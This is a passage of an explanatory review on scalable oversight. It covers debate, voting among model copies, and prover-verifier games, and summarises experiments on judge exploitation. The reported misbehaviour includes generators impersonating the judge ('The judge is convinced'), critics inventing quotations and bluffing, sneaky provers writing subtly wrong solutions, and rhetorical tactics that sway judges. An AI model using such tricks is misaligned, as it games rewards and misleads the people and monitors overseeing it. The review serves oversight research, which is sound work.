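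Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success of oversight in four games changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to about ten wins for every loss. They modeled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate, which is still too low for an overseer to rely on. The rates were 13.5% for Mafia, a game of hidden roles, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates fell further when the system under oversight was stronger.

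### When debaters argue against their own beliefs

Debate experiments usually assign each model a side, so a model may have to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects how well models argue. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated both sides before an AI judge.

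All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another AI model compared individual arguments with the writers' identities hidden, it rated those against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant. Models also cited more evidence when they argued against their beliefs. If these ratings are accurate, a judge who rewards the better-written argument could favour an argument for a position its writer believes is wrong.

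This result doesn't directly measure accuracy, because the questions had no correct answers. The judge's own opinions may also explain part of the persuasive advantage, since a debater defending its own belief may often have been defending the judge's belief too. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing.

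When the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, the judge favoured the second debater in nearly every pairing. Swapping the order or having both sides speak at the same time prevents a debater from winning merely by speaking last.

### Discussion among models and the power of voting

In many papers, "multi-agent debate" means that several models answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote, with no opposing sides or separate judge. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of the improvement came from the discussion and how much from the vote. The table gives the average accuracy on seven tests. Each discussion involved five copies of the model and ended with a vote.

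| Model | One answer | Vote among five, no discussion | Two rounds of discussion | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

For both models, an immediate vote was more accurate on average than any amount of discussion. Discussion did better on some individual tests. For instance, when the models took different professional roles, discussion reached 84% on medical questions, compared with 82% for voting.

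Choi and colleagues explain the general result with a mathematical account of how beliefs change. For example, a model's belief could be an urn of ten balls, six of which stand for the right answer, so that the model answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from copies with the same belief and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three of the five are right, so the urn is expected to contain nine right balls out of fifteen, which is still 60%. A single discussion may move the model towards or away from the truth, but the average does not change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

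Voting raises accuracy in this example. If there are two possible answers and five copies, each right 60% of the time, make independent mistakes, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 copies, it is right 85% of the time. Voting favors whichever answer is more common, so it can also lower accuracy. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time.

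*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a step in which each model critically examines the answers it has read. Discussion then raises expected accuracy if this critique favours the right answer more strongly than the model's existing belief does. In the urn example, suppose the critique adds another five balls, of which four are right on average, instead of the three expected from the existing belief. With the five balls from the other models' answers, the urn holds 13 right balls out of 20, and accuracy rises to 65%.

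Later rounds add less because each new ball changes a fuller urn less. If the critique keeps its one-ball advantage, accuracy rises to 68% after the second round and 71% after the third. The guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Discussion also weakens the final vote because models that read the same arguments start making the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues express this as an effective number of voters, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the number of models and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers. With a correlation of 0.5, five voters count as only 1.7 independent ones. This could explain why accuracy in the table falls with further discussion even though the martingale model predicts that each voter's average accuracy stays the same.

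The same reasoning helps explain the results with critics and judges. Checking a critic's counterexample gives a judge new evidence about which opinion is right, while counting the critic's disagreement only adds another opinion. Choi and colleagues showed how much such evidence could help by using an answer key to keep models from abandoning a correct answer. After five rounds, the Qwen model's average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% in ordinary discussion. An overseer has no answer key, but a useful critique can partly serve the same purpose.

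Panels of judges can also lose information through discussion. In 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, majority votes among three people who had read the same debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Some participants also discussed the debate in small groups after reading it, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of three that did not have to agree, the only correct judge gave in to the other two 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the only incorrect judge. But in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

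### Comparisons at equal cost

These results show why a fair test of debate must give the alternatives the same amount of computation. Five models that each answer once and then discuss for two rounds produce 15 answers, or 30 if they discuss for five rounds. Two rounds of discussion made the Llama model 7 points more accurate than a single answer, but 3 points less accurate than a vote among five, which used a third as many answers. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate on reasoning tasks did no better than majority voting with the same number of responses.

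Judged debate needs similar comparisons. Khan and colleagues limited the transcripts of both debate and consultancy to 900 words, so a judge did not receive more text from two debaters than from one consultant. In a preliminary check on the amount of computation used, Elasky and colleagues added a second independent consultant. This did not close the gap with debate on the programming tasks, which suggests that the critic contributed more than extra text. They left the same test on logic puzzles for later work.

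Instead of adding a second consultant, the judge could use the same computation to attempt the problem several times and take a majority vote, or to read several independent critiques rather than one critique and a set of rebuttals. If these alternatives were as accurate as debate, the gain would come from the additional computation, and the overseer would not need a debate to obtain it.

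## Training to win and exploiting the judge's errors

Most of the debaters described so far never learned from the judge's verdicts. When training uses verdicts as rewards, it reinforces whatever helped the debater win, which may be a sound objection, extra length, jargon, a confident tone or a claim that the judge already agrees. Judge exploitation means winning through the judge's systematic errors rather than with a better answer. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

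### How far rhetoric moves people

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) measured how far such tactics sway human judges. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both worked from the same evidence and were told not to invent facts.

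The researchers then generated versions in which one side used one of four tactics: framing the case early so that later evidence seemed to fit (anchoring), arguing at greater length, committing logical fallacies, or using jargon. The culprit's accuser used the tactic in half of these versions and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half, which separated the effect of the tactic from the effect of being right. Including four unaltered debates, there were 68 debates in all. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect, and those who chose correctly received a small bonus.

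On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of the four was statistically significant alone, and the experiment was too small to show whether their effects differ.

For an undecided judge, a shift of 8.6 points raises an even chance to 59%. In the worked example from the first section, this adds about 0.35 to the log-odds. If only the wrong side used the tactic, the judge's accuracy would fall from 73% to 66%. If both sides used it equally well, accuracy would stay at 73% and the effort would be purely positional.

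The size of the effect depends on how the researchers chose the debates. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the average covers only tactics that had already worked on an AI judge. Training selects tactics in a similar way, but from far more attempts. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not come from length alone.

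The opponent's speeches stayed the same when the researchers added a tactic, so the opponent could not expose it. Exposure might help, because the 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, those 88 may have been more careful readers. Participants who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons.

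Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is harder to interpret because the speaking order was fixed within each story. There were only four stories, and the two in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

### How training finds the judge's weak points

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use. A model in training can find these tactics without instruction and without a plan to deceive. If the judge accepts wrong answers more often when they sound confident, confident wrong answers will score well and the model will learn to give them more often.

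Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a model answers correctly 70% of the time. Its average reward is 0.72. If it learns a trick that makes the judge accept 80% of its wrong answers, its reward rises to 0.87 while its accuracy stays at 70%. To get the same reward without the trick, it would have to raise its accuracy to 95%. The trick also weakens the incentive to improve, because each extra percentage point of accuracy now adds only 0.001 to the reward instead of 0.006.

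Random errors by a judge do less damage than systematic ones. A judge who sometimes errs by chance gives a noisy reward, but over many debates correct answers still earn more. A judge with a systematic error rewards the same mistake every time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in oversight. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, and one of their key assumptions is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough.

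### Training with and without a critic

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about reading questions, and their judges became more accurate. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

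Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure accuracy, since an overseer who had the answers would not need a judge.

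The model in training wrote a solution as the generator, then argued against it as the critic. The judge then decided eight times whether the generator's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The comparison runs had no critic, and the judge saw only the solution. Another run based the reward on the known answers, which gave an approximate upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

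The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, much as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it.

| Source of the reward | Reward during training | Judge's correlation with the truth | Accuracy during training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | Rises | Falls steadily | Rises, then declines | 72.6% |
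| Judge, with critic | Rises less | Stays stable much longer | Rises, then levels off | 74.7% |
| Known answers | Rises | No judge | Rises, then levels off | 77.3% |

The correlation is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Measured by peak accuracy, adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on known answers.

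The lasting accuracy matters more than this two-point gain in peak accuracy. The researchers needed the known answers to find the point in each run when accuracy was highest. An overseer without those answers would see only the reward, which kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, and would probably train for too long. With a critic, accuracy levelled off, so it mattered much less when training stopped.

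Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. They compared four runs with a critic to three without. Their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point difference look more certain than it is.

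Without a critic, the generator learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an opponent who was not there. With a weaker judge, these included the sentence "The judge is convinced." In the main experiment, this impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments became more superficial and shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator did not develop these habits, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

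These tricks carry over easily from one problem to another. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, a model trained on known answers scored noticeably lower on new problems, while the score of a model trained on the judge's verdicts fell less. They suggest that a judge's errors are much the same across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few exploitable problems could teach a habit the model uses everywhere.

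The models also learned to ignore instructions that conflicted with their rewards. The critic's default prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for votes against the generator. This effect could also help the overseer. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

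Simpler changes without a critic did worse than the judge alone. When the judge was asked to choose between two solutions, the generator learned to exploit its errors faster. Requiring the generator to write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### Limiting the critic's words

Debate worked in these experiments only because the critic had a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. In a post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. This fits contest models' prediction that effort grows when it isn't penalized. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained by debate will probably learn to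 exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

A critic that always wins leaves the generator with little to learn from. A correct solution becomes more likely in training only if it scores higher than the generator's incorrect attempts. If the judge rejects every solution, correct and incorrect ones score the same.

A penalty that grew with the number of excess words enforced the limit on critique length. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning, so the critic could still think at length. But a short critique may not be able to explain a subtle error. If a critic needs 400 words to show why a step fails, it may have to assert the error without the explanation a weaker judge would need to check it.

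The word limit did not make the critic honest either. Some critiques identified steps that the generator had skipped, but others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. When allowed 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although the generator's accuracy remained stable.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They keep only the generator's first answer after training, so they mostly do not mind if the critic lies, as long as the generator learns to answer correctly. But they concede that the critic's bluster inspires little confidence, and that limiting it may cause subtle flaws to be missed. They also suggest running full debates occasionally after training to catch bad behaviour, but a critic that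 has learned to bluff would be much less useful for that.

The critic could apparently recognise errors better than it could explain them. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward it, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or reluctant to change its mind. A better critic may therefore add little unless the judge also becomes better at using the critic's feedback.

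### A reply for a weaker judge

In the experiments without training, rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. They mattered more when the critic had learned to win and the judge was weak.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Its verdicts stayed most reliable when the generator could reply to the critique, less so with a critique alone, and least without a critic. The generator's accuracy followed the same order. When the generator could reply, its accuracy almost matched what it reached under the stronger judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, a reply did not help.

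The weak judge needed the reply because it believed the critic too easily. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied with capital letters and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading the replies. A program that marks genuine quotations, like the tool Khan and colleagues gave their debaters, would be a simpler remedy for the invented ones.

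### Better solutions from worse debates

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, also trained one model as both proposer and critic. The debater was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions were the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training and ended higher than with consultancy but lower than with known answers.

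The judge's verdicts became much worse. In the longer version of the debate, where each side spoke twice, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and then attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer.

Solutions can improve under such a judge because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as incorrect ones. Wells and colleagues compared each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, so low rewards overall did not matter as long as this difference remained. If the critic's attacks eventually made the judge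 reject everything, the difference would disappear.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic the last word and rewarded it only for persuading the judge to reject the solution. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They do not yet know whether these fixes would last or whether the critic would keep finding new tricks.

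With a stronger judge, the spurious attacks developed more slowly, but accuracy no longer differed clearly between the training methods. These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into improving the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

### Does the critic need to learn?

If a trained critic learns to bluff, an untrained one might be better. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues tested this without training a model. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every solution-critique pair. They then calculated what would happen if each side could make several attempts and submit the one the judge scored highest. With ten attempts, a side has a 65% chance of submitting something from the top tenth of what it can produce.

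Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score made them more likely to win but less accurate on programming problems. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy. Also selecting the critic's best attempts made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of task. Most of the benefit came from having a critique at all rather than from the critic's effort to win.

A reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming problems and abstract puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. Debate also did better than giving the proposer the same number of extra thinking tokens on the first two, but worse on formal proofs.

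Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential that the critic learns too, because in their preliminary runs, training against a frozen critic did no better than training without one. The methods may explain the disagreement, since best-of-N selection treats each problem separately and cannot reveal a trick that a model gradually learns to use across problems. A frozen critic may be good enough against a model's ordinary attempts, but not against a model that has adapted to it over thousands of training steps.

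| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | 28 problems in programming, formal proof and abstract puzzles |
| Skill at the start | Slightly below the judge's 67% | Already high without a length limit | Below 60% on each selected problem |
| Method | Training the whole model | Training with short outputs | Selecting the best of several attempts |
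| Critic | Learns, with a limit of 50 to 150 words | Learns, and has the last word | Fixed, or selected for winning |
| Effect on answers | More accurate, and stays so | More accurate | More accurate with a critic on most tasks |

The proposer's starting skill affects what a critic can learn. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, an honest critic loses 19 debates out of 20, and bluffing is almost the only way to win more. A proposer that is right 67% of the time leaves the critic many more real errors to find. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems it was given, and think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted it to 768 tokens. Some of its later gains may have come from learning to work within that limit. In any debate, the critic's incentive to bluff should also grow as training makes the proposer more accurate.

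The null result from Arcadia Alignment does not rule out a small benefit from better critics, because the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so a critic often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had become suspicious.

### Juries and the judge's blind spots

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argued that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and proposed diverse juries as a remedy. A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. The eight votes in the Google DeepMind experiment came from the same frozen model, so combining them reduced its random errors but not its systematic ones.

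If a tactic fools 30% of possible judges, it will fool most of a jury of five independently chosen judges only 16% of the time. But a tactic that fools most judges will fool a jury even more often than a single judge, so a debater that trains against a jury has an incentive to find such tactics. The jury still makes winning tactics harder to find, because exploiting a quirk of one model is no longer enough.

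Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and of AI judges. Weighted voting, which counts some jurors' votes more than others, raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest of any method they tried with several human judges. No type of panel produced a significant gain for AI judges, even as the panels grew. The debaters had not trained against any of these juries, so the experiment did not test how well a jury resists exploitation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, instead predict when each AI judge will be reliable and assemble a jury for each case.

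Changing the rules of debate could also make it less dependent on a faultless judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, as in the theoretical protocols, but Bob may also change the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument holds up despite these changes, so a few real errors by the judge cannot make a false claim win.

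The judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer half of their debates towards that 1%. The judge would then be wrong half the time, even though the original estimate was correct. But a developer can see which questions trained debaters put to the judge. Giving a sample of these to larger and more expert teams, with more time for each question, would show how often the judge gets them wrong.

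## Prover-verifier games and the price of checkable answers

In the debate training described so far, the judge never changed, so a trick that fooled it once kept earning rewards. A prover-verifier game retrains the judge on the tricks that worked. This requires training problems with known answers, which many overseers lack.

### From interactive proofs to a learned verifier

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) traces prover-verifier games to the interactive proofs that Goldwasser and colleagues defined in 1985. A powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak but trustworthy verifier, which accepts or rejects a claim. As in prover-estimator debate, the system should be complete, so that true claims can be accepted, and sound, so that false ones cannot. With enough rounds of questions, a verifier can use a single prover to settle any problem in PSPACE,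 the same class that debate covers with two.

In classical interactive proofs, a mathematician designs the checking procedure. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, had neural networks learn one instead. Their verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier says yes. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the true answer is yes and tries to deceive it when the true answer is no.

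In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign, but could examine only part of the image. The prover sent it a position to examine. When there was a blue plus, the prover learned to send its position. When there was none, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to inspect the patch and reject it.

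Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover's messages against it. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim. A verifier trained alongside a fully cooperative prover rejected none, because it had learned to accept the messages without checking them.

The order in which the players commit to their strategies also matters. If the prover commits first, the verifier will use any information in its messages to separate true claims from false ones. Because the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier says yes, its best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone". If the verifier commits first to a sound way of checking, the prover does best by supplying a real proof wherever one exists. They proved that if the verifier commits before it sees the problem, the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete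 and sound protocols.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to written solutions, using a large and a small model from the GPT-4 family. They trained the prover on half of the grade-school math problems and the verifier on the other half.

In each round, the small verifier first trains on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, learning to score the correct ones higher. The large prover then trains against this verifier. It is prompted to be either helpful or sneaky and writes a batch of solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Both models return to their starting weights for the next round, and only the verifier's training examples change.

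Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution. Let *q* be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role, meaning correct for the helpful role or incorrect for the sneaky one, and 0 otherwise. In theory, the prover's reward *r*(*v*, *q*) must meet two conditions:

- *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for any two scores, so a solution that suits the role always earns more than one that does not.
- *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂, so among solutions that suit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

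The reward that worked best in practice departs from the first condition. It uses *V*′, the solution's score minus the average score of its batch.

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average score | *V*′ | −*V*′ |
| Incorrect, above-average score | −*V*′ | *V*′ |
| Average score or below | −1 | −1 |

Suppose four solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5. The top one is wrong and the next is correct. A helpful prover earns −1.5 for the wrong solution and 0.5 for the correct one, while a sneaky prover earns 1.5 and −0.5. Either prover earns −1 for each of the other two solutions, even if they are correct.

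Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows both conditions more closely, in which the prover receives the verifier's score if its solution suits its role and −2 if it does not. The verifier trained less well under this reward. Solutions from the two roles soon became recognisably different in style, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to tell them apart by style instead of checking the mathematics. The verifier can learn about errors from a sneaky solution only if that solution otherwise resembles a helpful one.

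### When deception is useful

The sneaky prover's effort is informative as long as the verifier keeps learning from it. According to OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a trick that convinces the verifier in one round fails in the next, so the prover has to find another.

The false solutions became much subtler. An early one answered a question about lemonade sales by speculating about why the seller had gone into business. A later one calculated how much two flatmates should pay for paint, and its only error was to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, it had the flatmates buying four gallons instead of three.

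The sneaky prover also needed more training steps to find such solutions in later rounds. To check that the verifier had improved, Kirchner and colleagues trained three kinds of new attacker that had no helpful role. After the initial round, none of them succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three until round 4.

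Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, found a similar benefit when a verifier judges individual steps of a solution. Their generator alters a correct step and scores 1 if the step becomes wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. Half of the verifier's training examples come from current and past generators, so that it can still detect older kinds of errors. Models were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate when they chose their steps with this verifier than with the strongest competing one.

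If training stops while false solutions still convince the verifier, the last round of deception has improved the sneaky prover but not the verifier. OpenAI says training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer succeed, but a prover that fails within 8,000 steps might succeed with more. The developer also keeps a model that has practiced misleading its verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such skills could be used to manipulate people.

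A low rate of successful deception is not very reassuring if the deceiver has not trained to deceive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions to Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with no special training as a verifier. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet was told that it faced a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. A prover that adapted to Haiku over thousands of attempts might deceive it much more often.

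### How small the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifier's size by its pretraining compute relative to the prover's. Training was similar at ratios from 1/1,000 to about 1/63. At 1/10,000 it became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When asked a question about a father's age, one prover wrote repeatedly that it would define useful concepts, then gave the answer in dollars.

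A verifier as large as the prover did not work well either. The prover solved problems accurately, but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, while a very small verifier may be unable to check the work. They could not rule out that better training settings would have helped at both extremes.

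A moderate gap in ability between prover and verifier is convenient for oversight, because the verifier stands in for a person who is weaker than the model. But nobody knows the equivalent ratio for a human checker, and a ratio that works for school arithmetic may be far too small for research mathematics.

### Whether people can check the solutions

The developers wanted solutions that people could check, but no person took part in the training. To find out whether the benefit carried over to people, they asked 75 contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, and collected 15,983 judgments. The contractors saw correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers and did not learn whether their judgments were right.

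As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and far more of them were correct. A model trained only for correct answers became less legible. It began solving each problem in several ways within one solution, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they did judging less optimised ones.

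The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, whose accuracy fell in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected their accuracy.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% and 80%, respectively. This loss of about 20 percentage points is the legibility tax. OpenAI describes the helpful prover's improvement as half of what training for correctness alone achieved.

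The reward explains much of the lost accuracy. The prover has to find the answer and convince a far weaker model in the same text, and a correct solution with a below-average score gets a reward of −1, the same as a wrong one. If trying three methods makes the prover more accurate but confuses the verifier, training discourages the extra attempts. The helpful and sneaky roles also share one set of weights, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

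Training a model to give checkable answers does not have to reduce accuracy this much. Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might overstate the loss, because they made the model's working text serve as its explanation. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, rewarded usable reasoning without losing accuracy. They cut a model's reasoning short and gave an extra reward if a smaller model could continue it to the right answer. Accuracy was 77.0% on one collection of competition problems, compared with 76.2% when only the final answer was rewarded, and 92.0% on grade-school problems, compared with 89.4%.

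In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model could recover the answer from another model's reasoning alone. Training only for correct answers made this harder on 17 of 40 tasks. When training also rewarded reasoning that was sufficient to recover the answer and that the model relied on, both qualities improved and accuracy stayed about the same.

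Both experiments show that readable reasoning can require little sacrifice, but neither included an adversary that wrote convincing false solutions, so a verifier that resists deception may still require more. Rewarding solutions for being easy to judge can also cause problems on its own. *$V_1$* (2026) warns that when a solver and a verifier train together, the solver may start submitting empty solutions, because the verifier can earn a high reward by rejecting them.

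Today's models show some tension between accuracy and legibility even without such games. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weak models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness. But a model can be good at both, as Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness.

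### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another turn its work into a clear explanation. Kim and Lee built a game around this idea. They train a solver for correctness, then freeze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution convincingly while keeping its answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes a convincing case for a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as before.

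Since the solver no longer changes, the verifier cannot push it towards simpler but less accurate methods. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts all the translator's correct solutions and no incorrect solution from any source. The proof assumes that some verifier can classify every solution correctly, which a small model may not be able to do.

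Experiments with the game used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models as the solver and translators, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the verifier.

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school math |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Accuracy fell 35 points in the ordinary game, much more than in the original experiment, which may partly reflect the smaller models or the way Kim and Lee trained them. They also note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another cause of the loss.

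Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they ran no human evaluation, so the experiment did not measure whether people can check them. The solver is wrong 43% of the time, and a faithful translator then presents the wrong answer. During training, the reward penalises the translator for making such answers especially convincing, but in use it gets no signal about which answers are wrong. The accuracy in the table would be the same whether people could spot all of these errors or none.

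A translation also may not describe how the solver reached its answer. That matters little to someone who only wants to check a calculation, but an overseer looking for signs of bad intentions would need the original reasoning. Separating solving from translating could help here too, since Kirchner and colleagues worry that pressure to make a model's written reasoning look good might teach it to hide its intentions.

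### Debate and tasks without an answer key

The verifier sees one solution at a time, like the judge in a consultancy, with no opponent to point out the solution's flaws as there would be in a debate. But after every round, the verifier's mistakes are corrected using the answer key.

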